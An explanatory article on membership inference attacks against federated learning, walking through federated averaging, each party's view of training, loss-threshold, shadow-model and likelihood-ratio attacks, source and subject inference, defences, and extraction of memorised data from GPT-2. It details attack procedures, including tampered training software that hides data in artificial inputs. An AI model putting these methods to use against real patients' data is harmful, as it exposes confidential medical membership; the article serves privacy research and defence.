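# Membership inference attacks on federated learning clients: why they matter although they leak less than memorisation attacks

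## Federated learning and who can see what in it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with several owners. Each owner, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them into a shared model. Researchers at Google coined the term in 2016 with phones in mind. Hospitals have since become the other standard example, because pooling their records would produce better models but privacy rules often prevent it.

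*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of several hospitals that train a shared model to predict COVID-19 diagnoses without any record leaving its hospital. Someone who obtained a named patient's record could try to infer whether it was used in training from the model's behaviour or its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). This is a membership inference attack. Bai and colleagues call it a record-level attack if it aims to find out only whether the record was in the hospitals' combined training data. A source-level attack also identifies the hospital, and so perhaps roughly where the patient lives.

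Hospitals work together in this way in the Cancer AI Alliance, which joins Johns Hopkins with three other American cancer centres, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025). The alliance began with eight projects on de-identified data, which by Dana-Farber's count covers more than a million patients. The projects were still pilots in March 2026 (Fred Hutch, 2026).

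*Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* (Jackson, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 22,234 people at six HIV care sites in five countries of Latin America and the Caribbean. It simulated the federation by splitting an existing dataset by site. The models predicted death, tuberculosis and certain cancers, not HIV. But every patient in the data had HIV, so anyone who learned that a person's record was in the training set would also learn that diagnosis.

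### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard procedure, federated averaging. This procedure remains the baseline in medicine, according to the review *Safeguarding biomedical AI*.

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks some or all of the clients and sends them the current global model, $w_t$, which is a long list of parameters. Each client then trains on its own records in the ordinary way. It takes a small batch of them, computes the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the model's error fastest) and moves the parameters a short step the opposite way. After one or more passes through its records, client $k$ has a local model, $w_{t+1}^k$. It sends this model, or the difference between it and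 $w_t$, back to the server, which takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of records that client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total across all clients in the round. The server sends out the new model and the next round begins.

For an example with two clients, take the sizes of two sites in the HIV data, 1,424 patients in Mexico and 382 at one of the two sites in Honduras, and follow a single parameter with invented values. It stands at 0.50 when the server sends the model out. Training in Mexico moves it to 0.60, and training in Honduras moves it to 0.20. The server computes

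$$\frac{1424}{1806}\times 0.60 + \frac{382}{1806}\times 0.20 \approx 0.515$$

Mexico has 79% of the patients and so 79% of the weight.

The site in Mexico can also work out the value Honduras sent. If it knows both patient counts, it can subtract the share contributed by its own 0.60 from the new average and recover the 0.20 from Honduras. So averaging hides nothing between two clients, but with fifty, the same subtraction gives only the combined contribution of the other forty-nine.

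McMahan and colleagues reduced communication by letting clients take many local steps per round, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending one gradient at a time. This also affects privacy. If a client takes a single step on all its data, its update is the gradient on that data, whereas after many steps the server sees only the model the client started from and the one it ended with. In *The Federation Strikes Back*, Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) consider this an advantage of the method.

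### A few hospitals or millions of phones

The number of clients varies widely. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In one, cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks. A system typically has between 2 and 100 clients, which are almost always online and can each take part in every round.

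In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones or other small devices. Google has trained models for its Gboard keyboard this way. The population is a million to ten billion devices, and the server selects 50 to 5,000 of them for each round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Each phone will probably take part once, and 5% or more of the phones in a round are likely to drop out.

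These figures affect how much one client can learn by spying on another. A hospital can collect every version of the global model and knows that the same few institutions shaped each one, whereas a phone owner gets perhaps one version, which combines updates from hundreds of strangers.

### What each party sees

The table below combines the threat models of Avent and colleagues with what Bai and colleagues add about eavesdroppers. It describes plain federated averaging, without the defences described later in this section.

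| Party | What it sees | When | Can it interfere with training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Each client's update separately, and every global model | Every round | Yes: it can alter the model it sends out |
| Another client | The global model, plus its own data and update | The rounds it joins | Yes: it can send back a doctored update |
| Eavesdropper | Messages it intercepts: global models on the way out, updates on the way back, or both | During training | No |
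| Customer who queries the finished model | Outputs for inputs of the customer's choosing: a label, often with a score | After training | No |

The server, the other clients and any eavesdropper who can read the traffic have white-box access, since they can see the model's parameters and compute gradients from them. The customer has black-box access, and can submit inputs and see outputs but not the parameters. Only the server routinely sees each client's contribution separately, so it is the most obvious candidate to carry out a source-level attack.

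Encryption in transit protects messages from eavesdroppers, but not from the server or the other clients, who are the intended recipients. Zhao and colleagues describe this encryption as a security measure for updates, and Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, list it among the matters to settle with a hospital's security staff at the start.

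Some people's access doesn't match any one row of the table. The engineers who run a project may see models from several training runs. A customer has only black-box access while the model stays on someone else's machine. Avent and colleagues point out that if the developer installs the model on phones, a person who fully compromises one phone has white-box access to it.

McMahan and colleagues argued that updates can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but it guarantees little privacy, because an update that spelled out every record in full would satisfy it. The second depends on the model. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a keyboard model that predicts the next word. Such models commonly have at least one parameter per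 vocabulary word whose gradient is non-zero only when that word occurs in the training text, so anyone who can read a single phone's update can list the words its owner recently typed. McMahan and colleagues concede much the same in a footnote. Avent and colleagues noted in 2019 that basic federated learning carries no formal guarantee of privacy, and Ellrott and colleagues were still warning hospitals in 2026 that it "is not a privacy panacea".

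### Loss, confidence and overfitting

Few models expose their training data so directly. Membership attacks usually rely on a weaker signal, the model's tendency to do better on the records it trained on than on similar ones.

A diagnostic model gives each possible answer, such as "COVID-19" or "no COVID-19", a probability, which is its confidence in that answer. Loss is a penalty for being wrong, or for being right without much confidence. A common choice is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A model that gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 99% has a loss of about 0.01 on that patient; at 60%, the loss is about 0.51. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over the training records.

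Up to a point, this also lowers the loss on new patients. After that, the model starts to overfit, which means it fits quirks of particular training records, such as one patient's odd combination of age and blood count. The loss on those records keeps falling while the loss on new ones levels off or rises. This opens a gap in loss between members (the records in the training data) and non-members, and Bai and colleagues cite experiments and theory that tie membership leakage to the size of that gap. A low loss on one record is still weak evidence of membership by itself, because some patients are easy to diagnose whether or not the model has seen them.

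McMahan and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, each on its own 600 images of handwritten digits. Each model made 20 passes through its images, which was roughly when the models began to overfit. The plain average of the two models had a clearly lower loss on the full training set of digits than either model alone. If hospital models behave similarly, the local models that reach the server contain more traces of individual records than the averaged model that everyone else sees.

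Small clients are the main concern. Both Honduran sites in the HIV study had fewer than 400 patients, and they were among the sites that gained most from federation, while Haiti, with 13,456 patients, gained almost nothing. The sites with the best reason to join may well be those whose updates are most prone to overfitting, though Jackson and colleagues did not test for leakage. Overfitting also depends on the kind of data. In *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) find that local models are prone to overfitting on a collection of tweets divided by author, where each client's text is short, noisy and different from other clients' text.

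### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation reveals the sum of the clients' updates to the server, but not any single update. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, or mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the example above, Mexico's weighted contribution is 1,424 × 0.60 = 854.4 and Honduras's is 382 × 0.20 = 76.4. If the mask is 500, the server receives 1,354.4 and −423.6, which still add up to 930.8. The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that a masked value looks completely random, and it can remove the masks of clients that drop out. With secure aggregation, the keyboard server's operator would learn that somebody typed a given word, but not who. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) applies the same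 idea to recordings of brain activity.

Masking hides individual updates from the server and from an eavesdropper, who can intercept them only in masked form. It does not hide the global model, which the other clients still receive, so the site in Mexico can still do its subtraction.

Differential privacy works on the results themselves. It adds random noise during training, so that no single record, or no single client, makes much difference to what comes out. Avent and colleagues give the standard definition. A randomised algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two adjacent datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible results,

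$$P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) + \delta$$

In record-level differential privacy, two datasets are adjacent if they differ by one record, while in the client-level version they differ by everything one client holds. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. Leaving aside $\delta$, a small allowance for exceptions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ means that adding a patient's record makes any result at most about 1.11 times as likely. At $\varepsilon = 5$ the factor is about 148, which by itself gives a patient very little protection.

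The right version depends on the client. A phone usually holds one person's data, so its owner would want client-level protection. For the site in Haiti, client-level protection would mean hiding the presence of 13,456 patients at once, when each patient needs only one record protected. A trusted server can provide client-level protection by limiting the size of each update and adding noise to the total. Clients that do not trust the server can add noise before they send anything. In both cases the noise reduces accuracy, and the loss can be large when there is little data. But the inequality limits how well any membership attack can do, because it compares training with and without a record.

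### Three claims

An attacker who succeeds at membership inference learns whether a record they already have was used in training and, if the attack is source-level, which client held it. Memorisation attacks can do far more damage, because the main kind, training-data extraction, recovers the content of records that the attacker may never have seen. The case for still worrying about membership inference rests on three claims. The first is that membership can itself be confidential, as it would be for a patient in the HIV data. The second is that membership tests help attackers recover training data from models that companies offer as a service. The third is that it is realistic to assume the attacker has only black-box access. That assumption fits a customer who queries a finished model, but in a federation of hospitals the server and every other client start with more access than that.

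## What a membership inference attack is and how it works

Researchers usually define membership inference as a game between a challenger, who trains a model, and an attacker, who guesses whether a given record was in the training data. The game involves a single model with a single owner, but attacks on federated learning build on the methods developed for it.

### The membership game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, give a widely used version:

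1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population, such as everyone who has taken a COVID-19 test, and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On tails, the challenger picks a fresh record from the same population, one that is not in the training set.
3. The challenger hands the record to the attacker, along with its correct label (in this case, the true diagnosis).
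4. The attacker can query the model and draw more records from the population, and then guesses how the coin fell.
5. The attacker wins if the guess is right.

An attacker who ignores the model wins half the time, because a record from the training set looks like any other record from the population. Any success beyond that has to come from the model. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) describe an earlier version of the game in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. On tails, their challenger draws from the whole population, including the training set. They argue that if the training set were excluded, an attacker could gain an advantage from knowing which records were likely to be in it, regardless of how much the model leaks. For a large population, the two versions hardly differ.

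Yeom and colleagues measure success by the attacker's advantage:

$$\text{Adv} = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 2\,P(\text{correct guess}) - 1$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker flags as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags as members. A perfect attacker has an advantage of 1, while one who guesses at random or flags everybody has an advantage of 0.

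The game favours the attacker, who starts with the complete record and its correct label and can get more data of the same kind. The even odds of membership also help the attacker. In most real populations, non-members far outnumber members, so a positive guess is more likely to be wrong.

### Thresholding the loss

The simplest attack directly uses the gap in loss between members and non-members. The attacker computes the model's loss on the record and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold.

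In an even cruder version, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly. The attack's true-positive rate is the model's accuracy on its training data, and its false-positive rate is the model's accuracy on new data, so its advantage is the difference between the two. For example, an image classifier in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) classified 99.94% of its training images correctly and 93.63% of new ones. The attack would flag almost every image, member or not. Its advantage would be 6.3 percentage points, and it would win the game about 53% of the time.

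Yeom and colleagues prove a more general result for any loss with an upper bound $B$. The attacker guesses "non-member" with probability $\ell/B$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the record. The advantage of this attack is the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records, divided by $B$. A model that overfits therefore always leaks some membership information.

Yeom and colleagues show that a model can generalise well and still reveal whether any given record was in its training data, if someone has tampered with the training program. For every real record, their program adds a few artificial ones, which it computes from the real record with a secret key. An attacker who has the key can work out the artificial inputs for a given person's record, query the model on them and check whether its answers match the expected ones. On ordinary inputs the model behaves almost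 as usual, and the neural networks for images that they trained this way lost very little accuracy. The attack requires a dishonest software supplier, which a hospital running closed-source training software would have trouble ruling out.

The loss attack's weakness against an honestly trained model is that it applies the same threshold to everyone. It will flag patients who are easy to diagnose as members, whether or not they were in the training data, and miss unusual patients, because the model's loss on their records may be moderate even after training on them.

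### Shadow models

For a stronger attack, the attacker needs to know how a model behaves on members and non-members of its training set, but doesn't know which records the target was trained on. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) solved this by training imitations of the target, which they named shadow models. The attacker chooses each shadow model's training data and so knows its members.

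The attacker first collects data that resembles the target's training data and trains several shadow models on different samples of it, if possible with the same algorithm or on the same commercial service as the target. The attacker then queries each shadow model on its own training records and on an equal number of other records, and labels the outputs "in" or "out". Finally, the attacker trains a classifier, called the attack model, to tell "in" outputs from "out" outputs, and applies it to the target's output on the record in question. Shokri and colleagues train a separate attack model for each class the target can predict, because outputs differ between classes.

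Shokri and colleagues describe three ways to get the data. An attacker may have real records from a similar population, or may know only summary statistics, such as how common each feature is, and generate records from those. An attacker with neither can start with a random record, change a few features at a time and keep a change only if the target's confidence in the chosen class goes up. Records that the target classifies with high confidence should resemble its training data. This search is feasible for a shopping history of 600 yes-or-no entries, but Shokri and colleagues warn that it may fail for high-resolution images. In a federation of hospitals, the attacker may not need to generate records, because a hospital that attacks its partners already has patient records in the right format.

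They tested the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, using models that Google's and Amazon's prediction services had trained on 10,000 shopping histories. It flagged nearly all the members. In the median class, 94% of the records it flagged were members for the Google model and 74% for the Amazon model. With purely synthetic shadow data, the attack on the Google model was still about 90% accurate. They also had Google's service train a model on records of hospital stays in Texas, to predict each patient's main procedure. For half of the 100 procedures, more than 70% of the flagged records were members. That model was badly overfitted, with 66% accuracy on its training records and only 51% on new ones.

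### The likelihood-ratio attack

Using a separate attack model for each class accounts for some classes being harder than others, but not for differences in difficulty between individual records. Carlini and colleagues introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which accounts for these differences by comparing, for each record, how models behave when trained with it and when trained without it.

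It is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. If an observation could have come from either of two known distributions, the best test at any fixed false-positive rate computes the observation's likelihood under each and compares the ratio with a threshold. Ideally the observation would be the entire target model, and the two distributions would be over the models that training could produce with and without the record, but nobody can compute those distributions. Carlini and colleagues therefore reduce the model to a single number, its confidence $p$ in the correct answer for the record, and use shadow models to estimate the two distributions of that number.

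Confidence itself is awkward to work with, because it bunches up near 0 and 1. The attack puts it on the logit scale instead:

$$\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale the values from many shadow models roughly follow a normal distribution (a Gaussian, or bell curve). Half of the shadow models have the record in their training data, and these give a mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and a variance $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$. The other half give $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$. If $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ is the value from the target model, the attack's score is

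$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

where $\mathcal{N}(\phi;\mu,\sigma^2)$ is the height of the bell curve at $\phi$. The attacker guesses "member" if $\Lambda$ is above a threshold.

The bell curves let an attacker aim for very low false-positive rates. With 128 shadow models that lack the record, the attacker has too few to measure a one-in-a-thousand event by counting, but can estimate it from a fitted curve. The estimate depends on the curve being accurate far out in its tail, where there is little or no data to check it against.

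Here is one LiRA decision, with invented means and variances. A diagnostic model gives the correct answer for a patient, Ana, a confidence of 97%, so $\phi_{\text{obs}} = \ln(0.97/0.03) \approx 3.48$. Ana's case is unusual. Shadow models with her record in their training data average 4 on the logit scale, and shadow models without it average 1. Both variances are 1, so the constants in front of the two curves cancel, leaving

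$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-(3.48-4)^2/2}}{e^{-(3.48-1)^2/2}} \approx \frac{0.87}{0.046} \approx 19$$

The target's confidence is about 19 times as likely if Ana's record was in the training data as if it was not. The model is also 97% confident for Ben, a textbook case. Shadow models average 3.6 with his record and 3.4 without it, again with variances of 1. His score is almost exactly 1, which is no evidence either way. The loss attack cannot distinguish the two patients, because the model's loss is 0.03 on both.

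With a threshold of 10, the attacker flags Ana, whose score is 19. For a patient like her, that threshold would catch 77% of the models that trained on her record and wrongly flag 1.2% of those that did not. If the attacker will accept only one false alarm in a thousand, the threshold for Ana has to be about 118, far above her score.

The score is also sensitive to the variances. If both were really 2 instead of 1, Ana's score would drop from 19 to about 4. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual way of testing LiRA can lead researchers to underestimate the variances. They typically train every shadow model on a random half of one fixed dataset. Because the halves overlap, the models resemble one another more than models trained on fresh data would. This can shrink the measured variance to about half its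 true value and make the attack look stronger than it is.

Carlini and colleagues generally used 256 shadow models. One small image classifier took them six minutes to train, so 256 would take about 26 hours. Each record is in half of the shadow training sets, so the same models work for every record in the dataset. To test a new record later, an attacker has to train new models that include it. Carlini and colleagues also describe an offline version that avoids this by using only shadow models trained without the record. It measures how unlikely the target model's confidence would be if the record were not in its training data. For Ana, a model trained without her record would be this confident about 0.7% of the time.

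### Why average accuracy misleads

Before LiRA, most papers judged an attack by its accuracy in the membership game. Carlini and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong measure, with the loss attack as their main example. They trained a model on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks, and kept the other images as non-members. They used ordinary precautions against overfitting, and the model classified 92% of new images correctly.

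Carlini and colleagues found that the loss attack was 60% accurate, but that this accuracy came from recognising images the model had not seen. The attack treats images with the lowest losses as the most likely members, yet it was right on only 48% of the lowest 1%, slightly worse than a coin flip. It was right every time on the 1% with the highest losses, which it treats as the most likely non-members. The attack is therefore of little use to someone who wants to establish that a given patient was in a training set.

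Carlini and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary attacks that are equally accurate on average. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, so it can hurt the users it identifies. The second is right 50.05% of the time for any user, which is too close to chance to hurt anybody.

They recommend fixing the false-positive rate at a very low level, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and reporting the attack's true-positive rate at that level. Random guessing makes the two rates equal. With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that 25 non-members are wrongly labelled as members. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

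| Attack | Accuracy in the game | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LiRA (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

LiRA is modestly more accurate than the loss attack. Under the stricter measure, it finds about 2,100 members while wrongly labelling 25 non-members as members, whereas the loss attack finds practically none. Most of the gain comes from treating each record separately and from the bell curves. Adding a separate threshold for each record raised the share of members the loss attack found from 0.0% to 1.7%. The logit scale and the bell curves raised it to 5.6%, and querying the model on shifted and mirrored copies of each image raised it to 8.4%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, LiRA reached 27.6% at the same false-positive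 rate. On a small language model trained on sentences from the text collection WikiText-103, it reached only 1.4%.

These figures are about five years old, and later work has qualified them. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the CIFAR-10 attack and at first got a similar true-positive rate, 10.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But the model's average loss was 71 times as high on new images as on its training images, even though its accuracy on the two differed by only six points. When they trained with stronger measures against overfitting, LiRA's true-positive rate fell to 2.7%. When they also started from a model pretrained on a much larger image collection, it fell to 0.5%. Accuracy on new images rose both times, from 93.6% to 94.1% and then to 97.0%.

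Jebreel and Sánchez also question how an attacker would set the threshold. Researchers often choose it by looking at the target's scores on records whose membership they know, but a real attacker has no such records. When Jebreel and Sánchez set thresholds from shadow models alone and aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the actual rate against the better-trained CIFAR-10 models averaged 0.033% and varied widely from model to model.

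Even the stricter measure averages over records, so it can hide the people most at risk. Jälkö and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aerni and colleagues in which the average true-positive rate was 4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but reached 99.9% for some individual records. Pooling records also hides differences in their false-positive rates. In the invented example, a threshold of 10 wrongly flags Ana 1.2% of the time and Ben practically never.

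Membership inference attacks tend to expose unusual records. Carlini and colleagues inserted images from other sources into the CIFAR-10 training data and found them easier to detect than ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Images with deliberately wrong labels were easier still. If medical models behave the same way, a patient with a rare combination of findings faces a higher risk than average.

Most newer attacks are designed to need less computation than LiRA. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2024) introduces RMIA, which measures how much more confident the target is in a record than reference models (the paper's term for shadow models) typically are. It repeats this for many random records from the population, and the record's score is the share of them with a lower result. With a single reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA had a true-positive rate of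 1.19% at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, against 0.48% for LiRA. With 254 reference models, RMIA reached 4.31% and LiRA 3.39%, a gap not much larger than the variation from one target model to the next. Jebreel and Sánchez maintain that no newer attack outperforms LiRA once the attacker has more than 128 shadow models. Both sides agree that LiRA does poorly when the attacker has only a few.

### Record, source and subject

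In a federation, the training set is the union of all the clients' datasets, $D_1 \cup D_2 \cup \dots \cup D_K$. An attacker may ask whether a record is in this union, and may also ask separate questions about the client that held the record and the person whose data it is.

In the game above, the attacker tries to determine record membership, which is whether a given record is in any client's training data. A client or an outside customer can try this using only the global model.

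Source inference is the step that makes an attack source-level: working out which client a training record came from. *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) defines it as finding the probability that a known training record belongs to client $k$, given the model that client $k$ sent to the server. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Source Inference Attacks*, prove that if every client is equally likely beforehand, the best guess is the client whose local model has the smallest loss on the record:

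$$\hat{k} = \arg\min_k\ \ell(w^k, z)$$

Here $z$ is the record and $w^k$ is the local model of client $k$. The server can compare the clients' losses on $z$ without departing from the protocol, since it already receives their models. It must first test whether $z$ was in the training data, because some client will always have the smallest loss, even on a record that no client trained on. *FinP* (2025) describes the attack as these two steps in sequence.

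Hu and colleagues consider it almost impossible for another client to find the source of a record, because a client sees only the global model and knows little about the other clients. That is reasonable when the clients are phones, but less so when they are a few hospitals that have signed an agreement with one another. If there are only two hospitals, either one can test the global model for a record that is not its own, and a positive result suggests that the other hospital trained on it.

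Subject membership concerns a person instead of a record. Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* that the usual game gives the attacker the exact record that may have been in the training data, which a real attacker often won't have. For example, someone who wants to know whether a face-recognition model was trained on pictures of a certain woman probably has some photographs of her, but not necessarily the ones in the dataset. In their definition, the attacker has to tell whether a model was trained on data from a set of people $S_0$ or from $S_0$ plus the person of interest. It doesn't matter which client holds that person's data, or whether several do.

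In a simple attack that adapts the loss threshold, the attacker takes several samples of a person's data, counts how many have a loss below a cutoff, and guesses that the person is in the training data if the count is high enough. To choose the cutoff, the attacker needs a few people whose membership is known. A second attack tracks the loss from round to round, on the theory that it will fall further for people whose data is in the federation. This attack suits an attacker who is the server or a client.

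The question about the person matters most for hospitals, because one patient's records may be spread over several of them.

Suppose that Ana had a chest scan at hospital A in 2021 and another at hospital B in 2023, and that both hospitals used their scans in the federation. An attacker has a third scan of her, from a private clinic that does not take part. This scan was not in the training data, although Ana's other two scans were. It came from neither hospital, but the smallest-loss rule would still attribute it to one of them. An attacker who had the 2021 scan instead would learn that it was in the training data and came from hospital A, but not that hospital B had also treated her.

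Hu and colleagues assume that each record has exactly one source, so their method would also go wrong if Ana had changed hospitals and taken a copy of her scan. *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024) combines the questions about source and person by testing each client's local model for signs of training on any of a given person's data. The test doesn't require knowing which records the client used. If it succeeded against Ana, it would identify both hospitals.

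## In what sense membership inference leaks less than memorisation

An attacker who tests Ana's 2021 scan for membership already has the scan, and learns at most whether it was used in training. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) call membership inference the "least revealing form of attack" on training data. They consider extraction more dangerous because it can recover secrets such as passwords verbatim.

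Memorisation is a property of a model, not an attack. Attackers can exploit it in more than one way, so the fair comparison is between membership inference and extraction.

### Memorisation, membership and extraction

A model memorises a training record when it retains details of that record beyond the general pattern. The clearest case is a neural network that trains on randomly assigned labels and then predicts them correctly. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) points out that random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network must have memorised them.

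Membership inference only tests whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data, whereas extraction gives the attacker the content of a record they didn't have. *Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) defines separate games for the two aims. In one version of the reconstruction game, the attacker gets every training record except one and must produce the missing one, exactly or to within a set error. Attribute inference falls in between, since the attacker has part of a record and tries to infer the rest.

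Memorised text can also leak when nobody is attacking. Carlini and colleagues found a memorised training example among 1,000 sample GPT-3 outputs that OpenAI had published. A membership leak requires someone who has a record to test whether the model was trained on it.

The names of these attacks are easy to confuse. "Model extraction" usually means model stealing, which copies a model's parameters, not its training data. "Memorisation attack" can mean an attack in which a malicious supplier of training software deliberately makes a model store its training data. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) describes several ways to do this. The software can write the data into the last few bits of each parameter, which barely affect accuracy. It can add a term to the loss that pushes the parameters towards values that encode the data. It can also add artificial inputs to the training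 set, with labels that encode the data. In a model with ten classes, the label of each artificial input could stand for one digit, so anyone who knew the ten inputs could recover a ten-digit phone number with ten ordinary queries.

A suspicious data owner can overwrite the last bits of the parameters with random noise, but the artificial inputs leave no visible trace in the parameters' distribution. The tampered training program that Yeom and colleagues built also uses artificial inputs, though it reveals only membership. From here on, "memorisation attack" means an attack on an honestly trained model, mainly training-data extraction.

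### Eidetic memorisation

Carlini and colleagues needed a definition of memorisation that they could check by querying a model. They call a string $s$ extractable if some prompt $c$ makes it the model's most likely continuation:

$$s = \arg\max_{s':\ |s'|=N} f_\theta(s' \mid c)$$

Here $N$ is the length of $s$, and $f_\theta(s' \mid c)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns the text $s'$ after the prompt $c$. If $s$ is extractable and appears in at most $k$ training documents, the model has memorised it $k$-eidetically. The smaller $k$ is, the more likely the memorisation is to be unintended and harmful.

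Their target was GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model trained on web pages. It could reproduce an entire standard software licence, but the training data contained thousands of copies of such licences, so $k$ was large. It also reproduced long random identifiers that each appeared in a single document, for which $k = 1$. Because $k$ counts documents, a string that occurs twenty times on one page still has $k = 1$.

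The definition cannot be applied exactly, because nobody can search all long strings for the most likely one, so researchers look at what the model generates instead. A prompt such as "Repeat the following sentence" would make any string extractable, so Carlini and colleagues use only short prompts. The definition also requires only that a suitable prompt exists, not that an attacker can find it. $k$ is also an imperfect guide to privacy. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an unreleased product whose name is still secret although it appears in many internal documents. Similarly, a phone number in thirty letters about one patient has $k = 30$, although it concerns only her.

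They recovered 604 memorised passages from GPT-2, 16 of which contained the contact details of private individuals. Yet GPT-2 had hardly overfitted, since its loss on its training data was only about 10% lower than on new text. A model can therefore memorise particular records word for word even when the average gap in loss between members and non-members is small.

Verbatim extraction requires a model that generates text or images, so a diagnostic model that returns only probabilities cannot output a patient's record. Attackers can try model inversion on a classifier, but this produces a blurred, representative example, such as a fuzzy face, instead of an exact training record. Membership inference works on both kinds of model. A customer who can only query a hospital's classifier may therefore be able to test for membership without being able to extract records verbatim.

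### Counting bits

Information theory can put numbers on the difference. Learning that something with probability $p$ is true conveys $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. If $p$ is the prior, meaning the probability that a record is a member before the attacker runs the test, a perfectly reliable answer conveys on average

$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

bits. This is the entropy of the prior, and it is never more than 1.

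| Prior | Bits from a "yes" | Bits from a "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Real attacks yield less information. On CIFAR-10, LiRA flagged 8.4% of members and 0.1% of non-members. If an image is equally likely beforehand to be a member or a non-member, learning whether LiRA flagged it provides about 0.04 bits on average, because LiRA flags so few images and the odds for the rest barely change.

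A random ten-digit phone number carries $\log_2 10^{10} \approx 33$ bits. An attacker who already knows the three-digit area code still gains 23 bits from the rest. By this measure, extracting one phone number reveals at least 20 times as much information as the best possible membership test does on average.

But a "yes" reveals far more than the average answer. At a prior of 1%, nearly every answer is a "no", which gives the attacker almost no information, while a "yes" gives 6.6 bits. A "yes" is also the answer that harms a patient in the HIV data.

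The small amounts leaked by individual membership tests add up. Suppose an attacker has the records of 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of being in the training data. A perfect test on all of them would yield about 81 bits, more than two random phone numbers contain. An attacker who is missing one field of a record can also test the record with each possible value filled in, and so use membership answers to recover the missing value.

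The more serious problem is that bits do not measure harm. GPT-2 reproduced one person's phone number that was already online as contact information for a software project, so anyone could have found it with a web search. Carlini and colleagues still count this as a breach of privacy, because the model can repeat the number in contexts the person never intended. A random identifier can carry over a hundred bits and mean nothing to anybody, while a woman may lose her job if her employer learns that her record was in an HIV dataset, which is only 6.6 bits of information.

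### Extraction as evidence of membership

If a model outputs a long, unpredictable passage, that is strong evidence that the passage was in its training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. They argue that an ordinary membership score is weak evidence in a lawsuit over whether a company trained a model on an author's work, because nobody outside the company can retrain the model without the work and see what the score would have been.

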